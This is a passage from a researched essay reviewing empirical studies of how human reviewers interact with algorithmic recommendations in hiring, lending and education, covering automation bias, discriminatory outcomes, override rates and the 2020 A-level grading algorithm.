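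Seeing a decision aid fail may work better than a lecture. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees see an aid fail during practice. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. A bank could similarly include files with known errors in an officer's training, as long as the officer doesn't conclude that the model is useless.

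Among other safeguards, the European Union's AI Act requires companies supplying high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the causes also lie in the organisation using the system, which the supplier doesn't control. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly think the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes and lead to the wrong remedies. The term suggests that the reviewer trusts the machine too much and needs a warning, but a warning does little for an officer who has ninety seconds per file, or whose file lacks the fact that the model missed.

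## What does human review change in hiring?

Surati and colleagues divide recruitment into five stages: designing the job, looking for candidates, screening applications, interviewing and making an offer. Employers now use software in at least the first four. It drafts job descriptions, searches for candidates and ranks CVs. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, it can also write interview questions and summarise transcripts. Avery, Ip and colleagues report in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026) that employers also widely use algorithms to assess recorded interview answers. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an online experiment with 1,919 participants, 75% said that AI had evaluated them before.

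A person usually makes the offer. But many companies let software reject applicants at the CV stage, so the person often chooses from a list software has already cut down.

### Overruling a hiring test

A manager who overrules a test may know something the test doesn't measure, or may be wrong. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li looked for signs of both in records from 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

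The firms' managers had always chosen whom to hire using CVs and interviews. The firms then added an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. An algorithm scored each applicant's answers green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could still hire anyone they liked.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. (The figure of about 15% in NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) comes from an earlier draft.) Managers had the final say in both cases, so the comparison can't show how well the test would have worked without them.

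Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, their term for cases where a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made about 32% of their possible exceptions hired people whose stays were roughly 6% shorter, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

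The researchers found no sign that managers' exceptions traded shorter stays for higher output per hour, which they could measure for about a quarter of hires. Nor do managers seem to have hired red applicants because that month's greens were unusually weak. When a manager hired a red applicant and later took on some of the people passed over, the greens stayed about 14% longer than the red hire and the yellows about 12% longer. The gap between yellow exceptions and passed-over greens was only 4%, which could be chance.

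The main weakness is that the records show who started work, not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all went elsewhere would appear to have ignored the test. The pattern held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how much discretion managers had.

These results are more favourable to a cap on overrides than the bail study's, because the managers who made the most exceptions tended to do worst. But Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers, and that some may have valuable information.

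### Does a reviewer filter out discrimination?

Employers should care about more than how long hires stay. A model's recommendations can also favor one race or sex over another, and companies often offer human review as the safeguard. Two large experiments tested this safeguard, and their results seem contradictory.

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with names and student societies that signalled their race. The researchers matched these four CVs for quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked that person.

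The AI recommendations were simulated, so the researchers could set the bias. For the better-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

- With no AI, participants had a 49% chance of shortlisting more white candidates than others. Neutral recommendations left this almost unchanged.
- With a bias copied from real language models, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.
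- When the AI recommended only white candidates, the figure was 90%. When it recommended only the others, it fell to 9%.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still affected by them. Those who called them unimportant were affected too, although they largely resisted an AI that recommended only white people for well-paid jobs and only non-white people for badly paid ones, perhaps because they recognised the stereotype. When the AI was equally biased in the opposite direction, their choices moved by about 49 percentage points.

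The 90% figure is the chance that a shortlist leaned towards the group the AI preferred, not the share of recommendations that people accepted. Since participants had to pick three of four equally good candidates, every valid shortlist leaned one way or the other, and a recommendation could settle which. Letting the AI break a tie is fairly sensible, and no single choice looks unfair. The discrimination appears only when somebody adds up the shortlists. A recruiter who reviews one vacancy at a time would struggle to notice it, but an employee who monitors the whole system could.

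Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Choices that went against stereotypes rose by about 13% when participants took the test first, though none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect varied with the status of the job but did not detectably vary with the AI's recommendation. The test may have reduced stereotyping without making people better at resisting the AI's advice.

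### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran their experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking, and built the task in three steps:

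1. They first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. To measure how well they would do a job, the researchers counted how many sums each could complete in five minutes. To measure how they would treat a lender, they gave each person a loan that tripled in value and let them decide how much to pay back.
2. They trained models to predict these results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, and its accuracy in the hiring task was 84.5% instead of 91.3%.
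3. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with no AI, the fair AI or the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same small extent. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

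Overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, as an EU Policy Lab summary (2024) put it. Some popular accounts report the opposite, such as Pulse-Z, which says that people "often blindly follow" AI recommendations. The misreading probably comes from less clear statements, like the one in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that overseers were "just as likely to follow" an AI whether or not it was fair. That is true, but they were unlikely to follow either a fair AI or an unfair one.

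The generic AI made the professionals' choices more discriminatory. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians.

People can mostly ignore an AI and still absorb its bias, because a small influence is enough if it always favours the same group. Suppose reviewers choosing between a man and a woman 1,000 times would pick the woman 520 times. If the AI nearly always grades the man higher and leads reviewers to switch 50 of those choices to the man, the women's total falls to 470. The reviewers now favour men instead of women, although 95% of their choices are the same as before.

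The German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and the Italians preferred Italian ones. These preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that human and algorithmic biases can intersect instead of cancelling out.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' low use of advice as algorithm aversion. This fits the definition, because following the advice would have paid better. But the researchers didn't test how the professionals would have treated the same advice from a colleague, so they may not have distrusted algorithms in particular. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals thought they were better than AI at judging case by case, which sounds more like confidence in themselves. They also had no feedback during the task that could have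 corrected them.

### Why the two experiments differ

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Online participants in the US | HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany |
| Pay | Flat fee | Depended on a chosen applicant's performance |
| Told about the bias | No | Yes |
| Applicants | Matched for quality | Differed in age, income, education and so on |
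| What the AI showed | Whom it recommended | A grade for each trait and an overall grade |
| Main result | Up to 90% of shortlists leaned the AI's way | Better-graded applicant chosen about 55% of the time |

The warning about bias can't fully explain why the professionals ignored the AI's advice. They ignored the fair AI just as much, even though the researchers had told them it would not discriminate. Pay doesn't explain much either, since it gave them a reason to take good advice.

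The applicants and the interface probably matter more. Wilson's participants had four minutes, long CVs and no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so a simple recommendation was useful. Gaudeul's professionals saw a short table of traits and had just told the researchers which traits they cared about, so they could apply their own ranking in seconds. The AI's grades also showed them exactly where it disagreed. Professional confidence may have contributed, although hiring experience made no clear difference among Wilson's participants. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment varied these features separately.

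Real recruiters face both situations. A recruiter with 300 similar CVs for a junior post is closer to Wilson's participants, and one choosing between two finalists is closer to Gaudeul's. If so, human review is likely to correct very little of the bias in a CV-ranking tool, while the recruiter's own preferences will matter more at the final stage.

### When software conducts the interview

Recruiters are supposed to learn from an interview what the application form leaves out. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether the interviewer has to be human. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

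The recruiters and the AI used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions, for instance about gaps in employment. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test score and decided whether to make an offer, and applicants knew this.

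The experiment therefore tested automated information-gathering. People are mistaken to cite it as proof that AI makes better hiring decisions than recruiters, because the AI made no hiring decisions.

Of every 1,000 applicants, about 87 received an offer after a human interview and 97 after an AI interview, an increase of 12%. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number still employed after a month rose by 17%. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did, and 61% had expected its interviews to be worse.

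Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those interviews higher scores. Greater generosity to people they had not interviewed themselves does not seem to fully explain the extra hires. If recruiters had only lowered the bar, those hires should have been less likely to last. But among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired were no less productive.

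Transcripts suggest this is because the AI covered slightly more of the required topics and had more of the kinds of exchange that predicted offers in human-led interviews. Jabarian and Henkel think the advantage comes from consistency. When dozens of recruiters each interview a little differently, some of the apparent difference between two applicants comes from their interviewers.

The AI interviews had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of calls had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. The interviews were short and structured, for entry-level jobs, and Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI currently suits that kind of role best. He took an unpaid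 advisory post at the firm after the study.

Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. Those who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked before asking them to choose, so the choice wasn't presented quite neutrally. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick the AI.

### What recruiters do with the judgment left to them

Reviewers in the experiments have a fixed task, but recruiters at work can change how they use their judgment. The 22 recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed in 2025 described doing so. They felt in control even where AI had written the questions and summarised the answers. Often they hadn't chosen to use AI. Some had company targets for using more of it, and others felt they couldn't otherwise keep up with applicants who used it.

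Those applicants have also made CVs less informative. One recruiter said that nobody is a perfect candidate, so a CV that matches the job exactly now makes her suspicious. Several recruiters relied instead on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and a sense of who would fit the company's culture, which they saw as the part of the job AI couldn't do.

Some of this soft information may be valuable. A recruiter who knows that a team's manager gives very little guidance can avoid sending a nervous beginner there. But "culture fit" is also a well-known way for bias to enter hiring decisions, and one of the recruiters admitted that her bias affected all her hiring. Meehl and Dawes worried about this kind of exception because it is hard to check.

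The interviews contain an example of the opposite. One executive didn't want to hire an applicant because somebody on her team already knew the person. ChatGPT put the applicant on the shortlist, the applicant did well on a take-home task, and the executive changed her mind. The interviews are people's own accounts of their work, so they can't show which happens more often.

Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters were losing skills, especially junior ones, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

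### How the three arguments fare

Studies of high-volume, entry-level hiring give little support to the flexibility argument. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, and an AI interviewer collected at least as much useful information as a human one. Human judgment may help more in hiring for skilled work. Hoffman and colleagues point to research by Danielle Li and Leila Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed signs of quality that CVs and other measures didn't capture.

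Where flexibility comes in the process also matters. The decorator has a four-month gap from caring for a sick parent. Software that rejects CVs with gaps would screen the decorator out before a recruiter could hear the reason, so a careful human decision at the end wouldn't help. PSG did little screening before its interviews, so nearly all eligible applicants could explain themselves to a human or automated interviewer. Employers who can't afford that many human interviews might be able to offer automated ones, if the extra reviewing time doesn't cancel the savings.

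Recruiters in the position of Wilson's participants would be moral crumple zones, held accountable for discriminatory shortlists without knowing that the AI was biased. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. Most of the responsibility therefore seems to belong with the employer, though legal responsibility may be divided differently.

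However, software can make it easier to hold managers to account. Before the 15 firms had a test, they couldn't easily tell whether a manager's surprising choice was good judgment or a mistake. With scores on record, a firm can check how long each manager's exceptions stayed in the job and ask the manager about any pattern.

The argument from moral capacity has mixed support. Wilson's participants treated racial groups equally without AI recommendations, but not when they were given biased ones. The professionals in Italy and Germany knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. Those interviewed put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. In PSG's survey of applicants, 3.3% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 6.0% after a human one, though only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

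Mercy is also harder to defend in hiring than in a courtroom, because a recruiter who gives the decorator a job out of sympathy usually turns down someone else who needed it. None of these experiments tests the claim that applicants are entitled to a human decision, whatever the results. Most of PSG's applicants were happy to talk to an AI, but they had been promised that a person would decide.

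## What does human review change in lending?

A good loan is easier to define than a good hire, because lenders can check whether the borrower pays the money back. They record every payment, so researchers can follow thousands of decisions for years. Lenders also differ a lot in how much they automate underwriting, which is deciding whether to lend and on what terms. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the range among American car lenders. Capital One and Ford Credit automate nearly everything, people at Nissan's finance arm handle more than half of its loans, and people at Fifth Third Bank handle all of them.

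The repayment test works only for applicants who get a loan. Suppose a loan officer overrides the bank's model 200 times, approving 100 applicants the model rejected and refusing 100 it approved. After three years, the bank can count how many of the people the officer approved have repaid. It will never know whether the people the officer refused would have repaid, so an officer who turns away good customers can look as careful as one who turns away bad ones. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on some of them and leave them with debts they couldn't pay.

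### Car loans in ordinary times

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an unusually large experiment at one of the ten biggest car lenders in the United States. The lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013. It randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the new system or to its human underwriters. The experiment covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans. It compares full automation with human underwriting, so it doesn't test what happens when a person reviews a model's advice.

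The lender made a profit of 26.4% on the loans its staff underwrote. Its profit on the automated ones was 2.7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 10.2%. The default rate was 1.6 points lower with automation, a relative decrease of 6.8%. This implies that nearly a quarter of the loans underwritten by staff defaulted, which means many of these borrowers were risky.

Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be. People and the automated system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On complex and risky ones, people's results got much worse while the system's stayed fairly steady. The flexibility argument predicts the opposite, that people should do best on the difficult cases.

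However, these underwriters probably had little soft information, because in this market the car dealer usually sends the application to lenders electronically and the underwriter doesn't meet the borrower. The result is strong evidence that people are worse at weighing up complicated records, but weaker evidence about a loan officer who can phone the decorator.

Some of the gap also came from the underwriters' incentives. For risky borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each deal, and they could offer risky borrowers an attractive rate just below that limit. Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters were especially likely to make loans in this range, at lower interest rates and to riskier people. After three years, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points lower for automated loans than for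 loans made by human underwriters. A lender could reduce this problem without replacing its underwriters by changing what it rewards them for.

The comparison covers only loans the lender made. A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, and these results don't show how many good borrowers each process turned away. The gaps remained among loans with similar credit scores, sizes and cars, so picking visibly safer borrowers can't fully explain them. Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to predict how many of those would default. Among about 19,000 loans that needed no prediction, the profit gap was similar, at 2.5 points.

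### Car loans in the pandemic

That experiment took place in a fairly stable economy. Khoei studied what happened when the pandemic made the past a poor guide to who would repay.

Khoei used credit-score cut-offs at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen as a substitute for assigning applications at random. The chance of an automated decision jumps at these cut-offs. At Nissan, for example, it rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. A borrower with 719 is nearly the same risk as one with 721, but is more likely to have a human underwriter. Khoei compared 179,968 loans on either side of the cut-offs, from before and after the pandemic began.

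Before the pandemic, loans near the cut-offs defaulted at similar rates whether underwriting was automated or done by people. This fits the earlier experiment, since these borrowers had fairly good credit. Afterwards, Khoei estimates, automated loans were more likely to default than those underwritten by people, by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three.

The last figure is far higher than the share of all loans in the sample that defaulted within three years (2.7%) because it is scaled up from a much smaller difference. After the pandemic began, crossing a cut-off changed the chance of automation by only about 5.5 points, so a difference in defaults of roughly 0.8 points between the two sides would become an estimated effect of over 14 points (0.8 ÷ 0.055).

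This method also magnifies the effect of anything else that changed at the same credit scores. During the pandemic, automated loans became larger, longer and more expensive relative to those decided by people. Khoei attributes this to people becoming more cautious while the software stayed the same. But if the lenders changed their terms for borrowers above certain scores, that could have produced part of this pattern, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

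A second comparison gives more plausible numbers. Khoei compared lenders that had automated all their decisions with lenders that used both automated and human review. Defaults within three years rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car. The earlier experiment also found automation's biggest advantage among riskier borrowers. Human review may therefore add the least for these borrowers in a normal year and the most in a crisis, much as the arithmetic of overrides suggested.

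Khoei argues that human underwriters knew government support had temporarily raised people's credit scores, and could guess which industries would lay off workers. The models needed new repayment data, which took time to arrive. The records show that people lent more cautiously, but don't show their reasoning. The gap narrowed over the following three years, probably because lenders updated their models.

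Lenders can't easily bring people in only when a crisis starts. Those that used both methods reduced their automated share by just 2.6 points, and Khoei notes that underwriters were already busy and new ones take a long time to train. A lender that wants human judgment in the next crisis may have to pay for it in the years when it reduces profits.

The people who run the system can also tighten the rules for everybody. Khoei cites research by Itzhak Ben-David, Mark Johnson and René Stulz into online small-business lenders, which cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 when their models became unreliable. Tightening the rules protects a lender quickly, but it also shuts out businesses that would have survived and repaid.

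### Officers with the final say

At a small-business lender in China, staff made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back to make the final decisions with the model's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It also wanted to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information (the kind that is hard to quantify) seemed more important.

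*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. For each application, the model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then spent about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who had taken the application. This is much closer to the kind of review described in the flexibility argument than a five-minute bail hearing is.

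The officers often disagreed with the model, which had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans they approved. On average, they offered larger loans than it recommended (161,846 yuan rather than 126,947) and charged lower interest (14.5% rather than 18.2%).

Chen and colleagues estimated what the company would have earned by following the model. Compared with that estimate, the officers increased profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent, but reduced it on about 43% of loans. In a December 2025 draft, they had found an average loss of about 0.5%. The main change was the interest rate assumed for loans that the model would have refused. The draft used the model's suggested rate, which was often so high that the borrower might not have accepted it. The newer version assumes that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. That assumption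 is more realistic, but if changing it can turn a loss into a gain, the average isn't a good reason to keep or dismiss the officers.

The gain also depends on the officers lending more. They approved about 27% more money than the model recommended and made about 9% more profit, so each yuan lent seems to have earned less. If the company could have lent the extra money to other customers on similar terms, much of the officers' contribution might disappear.

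The study is more informative about when officers did better or worse. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, the differences were roughly as follows:

- *Soft information* added 200 to 460 yuan. Officers did better when their notes recorded things like family support for the business or an explanation for a lawsuit. One borrower's pending case looked like a warning sign until the officer learned that the borrower was the one suing.
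- *Personal ties and targets* cost 600 to 1,000 yuan. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own home town, and when they were behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen.
- *Fatigue and complicated cases* cost 230 to 1,470 yuan. Officers did worse at the busiest hours, around national holidays, and with borrowers who also owed money elsewhere.

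It isn't clear why the complicated cases went badly. Chen and colleagues now see them as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the model is better at such cases and officers should have listened to it. In an earlier draft, they took the same cases as a sign that officers couldn't process so much information. The remedy would be to persuade officers to trust the model if they were averse to it, but to give them fewer of these cases if they were overloaded.

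In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted, with equal weight on each. Soft information then added more value and personal ties did less harm, which gives some support to the idea that accountability improves decisions. But fatigue and complicated cases did more harm than before. There was no comparison group, so other changes during the year may have contributed.

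The records contain no refused applications, because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping them. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refused someone the model had approved, but nobody can check how often those refusals were right. The study also can't show whether officers are good at predicting who will fail to repay, because almost all borrowers repaid at least the original sum. They did so partly because the company's debt collectors put pressure on them through their relatives and business contacts.

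### Where discretion helps

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested discretion more directly, in a randomized experiment with 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, and all of them used a service that scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. A randomly chosen half also got a slider for moving the limit up or down, with an instruction to use their expertise and private information. Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, but those with it increased their departures by 18% more than the others did.

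Overall, the customers of lenders with the slider went on to pay more promptly and have better credit scores. The improvement came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, including private firms on social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk. So a lender's private knowledge was useful where the model had almost no data. That group of firms gets smaller as models use more kinds of data.

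The slider made credit risk worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But those lenders received more orders afterwards, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model had been trained only to predict late payment, and Costello and colleagues point out that a person may be weighing several goals. As at the child-welfare hotline, an override that looks like an error by the model's standard can be sensible. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

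Lenders may also get better overrides by showing loan officers the main factors behind a model's recommendation. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether they could see those factors. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

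The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of corrections. Evaluators were most likely to correctly disagree with the algorithm when its output seemed inconsistent. If a model recommended refusing the decorator but listed only favourable factors, such as low debts and no missed payments, an officer would have a specific reason to check the recommendation.

Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that showing evaluators the reasons helped them choose better which cases to disagree on, without making them disagree much more often. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing reasons won't always have this effect, since the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a grade for every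 trait and still mostly ignored the AI.

### Racial gaps

Racial gaps in lending are hard to interpret because lenders can say they are responding to differences in risk. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines a case where that explanation doesn't work. In 2020 the US government created the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses through the pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government fixed the terms and guaranteed the loans in full, so a lender lost nothing if a borrower defaulted.

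Lendio, an online marketplace, sent about 280,000 applications to lenders more or less at random. At highly automated online lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely to get a loan as otherwise similar firms. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one. Applicants could try elsewhere, but Black-owned firms whose applications went to a conventional lender were also 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from the program.

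Howell and colleagues also followed smaller banks that automated their processing during the program. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, compared with similar banks that didn't automate. Part of the increase came about because automation made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks reach areas where they had no branches. But an increase of 4.3 points remained after accounting for the firms' size and location, and this increase was larger in places with more racial prejudice. That suggests automation left less room for staff to discriminate, for instance when choosing whose application to process first.

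The researchers mostly had to infer race from owners' names and locations, and one of them works for a company that processes financial documents for lenders. More importantly, the software in this study checked payrolls and handled paperwork. It didn't predict who would default, a task in which a model can learn from unequal histories. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues studied models that predict default in the US mortgage market and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning. Automating the paperwork can therefore reduce discrimination by staff even if automating the risk score introduces a different disparity.

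### Who gains from a more profitable loan?

Most of these studies judge decisions from the lender's side. That makes sense for a lender choosing a process, but borrowers can gain or lose in ways that profit doesn't measure.

In the car-loan experiment, the automated loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. If the decorator borrowed £15,000 over five years at 10%, an extra 0.44 points would cost about £195. For 1,000 such borrowers, the extra interest would total about £195,000, and there would be about 16 fewer defaults. Avoiding a default can save someone from losing a car and having trouble borrowing for years. But some of those 16 defaults may have been avoided because the lender refused the loan, leaving the applicant without a car. The profit figures don't separate these cases from defaults avoided among people who got loans.

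The Chinese officers' lower interest rates have the opposite effect. When an officer charges a borrower from their own home town less and the borrower repays in full, the company's profit falls and the borrower is better off. The lower rate may still be unfair to borrowers from other towns. The company collects debts partly by shaming borrowers in front of people they know, and its profit figures include the money recovered but not the harm to the borrower.

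A lender's profits don't measure what happens to the people it refuses. Automation doesn't necessarily lead to more refusals, and Khoei cites research by Gao, Yi and Zhang in which it gave high-risk borrowers more access to credit without raising defaults. But the Chinese officers approved thousands of loans that the model would have refused, and some of those borrowers may have had no other source of credit.

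Who gets this kind of help can depend on luck. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a report on German banks, describes a traffic-light system that, like the decorator's bank, sends only the unclear cases to an analyst. Most of these systems follow fixed rules, often using scores from credit agencies such as Schufa. The EU's highest court has ruled that Schufa's scoring can itself count as an automated decision. One bank adviser recalled thinking that parents on parental leave could never get a mortgage, because their income had temporarily fallen. A colleague told him to process the application manually, which made an exception possible.

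The decorator's bad year was similar, but the German parents needed an adviser who would ask and a colleague who knew that an exception was allowed. According to HIIG, some bank staff don't know whether their system uses fixed rules or AI, and borrowers often have little idea why a bank refused them. An applicant who doesn't know that a temporary drop in income caused the refusal has no reason to explain it.

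## What does human review change in education?

A university learns almost nothing about whether it was right to turn down an applicant, whereas a lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid. The results of the students a university admits don't settle much either, because good grades are only part of what it wanted. An admissions officer may also be trying to fill an orchestra and find more students from rural schools. Marking has a similar problem. If two experienced teachers give the same essay 6 and 8 out of 10, nothing that happens later shows which of them was right.

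Researchers therefore often can't count errors in education the way they did for bail judges. They can still check whether a score changes the decision or whether two markers agree. Where the aim is clear, such as helping students graduate, they can also check whether it was met.

### One applicant, two scores

Lee and colleagues studied admissions officers at a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle, using a method that didn't require them to say who deserved a place. Applications were rising and many applicants no longer sent test scores, so the university wanted another signal to help officers decide where to spend their time. A model estimated each applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions, and officers saw the result as a band from 1 to 10. There was no cut-off, and a person still reviewed every application.

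The obvious experiment would be to show officers a falsely low score for some applicants, which would be unfair to them. Lee and colleagues did this instead:

1. They trained two models of the same type on the same kinds of information. One learned from a single year of decisions and the other from two years. Both predicted admissions about equally well.
2. They scored all 19,545 applications with both models. The models put 73.2% of applicants in different bands.
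3. For each applicant, they chose at random which of the two scores the officers would see. The officers didn't know which model it came from.

If the scores influenced officers, applicants should have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher of their two scores. About 4.4% of those applicants were admitted, compared with 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, and the effect did not grow steadily as the two scores got further apart.

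The score could still have had a modest influence. The data rule out effects of more than about one percentage point, but where only 4% of applicants get in, one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The data also show that officers weren't simply following the score, which is reassuring for applicants whose scores depended on an arbitrary choice of how many years of data to use.

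The study doesn't show that admissions officers used the scores at all. They may have ignored them, or treated them as a rough guide and given little weight to the difference between a 6 and a 7. Every applicant had a score, so there was no comparison group without scores. Lee and colleagues call the scores "consequential inputs" because applicants with higher scores got in more often. But the models predicted this university's own decisions, so the same pattern would appear if no officer had looked at the scores.

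The experiment also can't show that the officers decided well. Its data don't distinguish an officer who resists the score because they read the essay perceptively from one who resists it because they like familiar schools.

These officers behaved very differently from the participants in the CV-screening experiment, whose shortlists were mostly skewed in the same direction as a biased AI. The officers were professionals with recommendation letters the models never saw, and the score was meant to direct their attention, not to recommend a decision. Lee and colleagues think such features may explain the resistance, but their study didn't vary them.

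### The 2020 A-level grades

In England, the government tried a system in which teachers supplied information but couldn't change the result. Most English university offers depend on A levels, exams that students take at about 18. When these were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, schools had to estimate the grade each student would have achieved, as Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) explain in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. They also ranked their students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected schools to be generous, so it used an algorithm to standardise the grades.

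Take a school with 20 history students. Leaving out some later adjustments, the algorithm worked like this:

1. It looked up the school's record. In recent years, say, 20% of its history students had got an A or A*, the top two grades.
2. It adjusted for how able this year's group was. Given their exam results at 16, national patterns would have predicted top grades for 25% of the earlier students and 30% of the current ones. The current group looks 5 points stronger, so the school's share rises to 25%.
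3. It gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The first five students get an A or A*, and the sixth gets a B.

The share for each grade was C + r(q − p), where C is the school's past share, p and q are the predicted shares for the earlier and current students, and r is the proportion of current students whose earlier results were available (all of them in this example).

The teacher's estimated grade played no part in this, except in small classes, where the school's record was too limited to rely on. A teacher who was certain that the sixth student deserved an A could help only by ranking another student lower. A brilliant student at a school with no recent A* grades could come first in the ranking and still not get one. The flexibility argument is about cases like these, and teachers had no way to enter what they knew into the system. The grading was fully automated,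 even though teachers had supplied the rankings. Ofqual did look for students whose grades might be unreliable, and in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) it concluded that an appeal process after the results was "essential".

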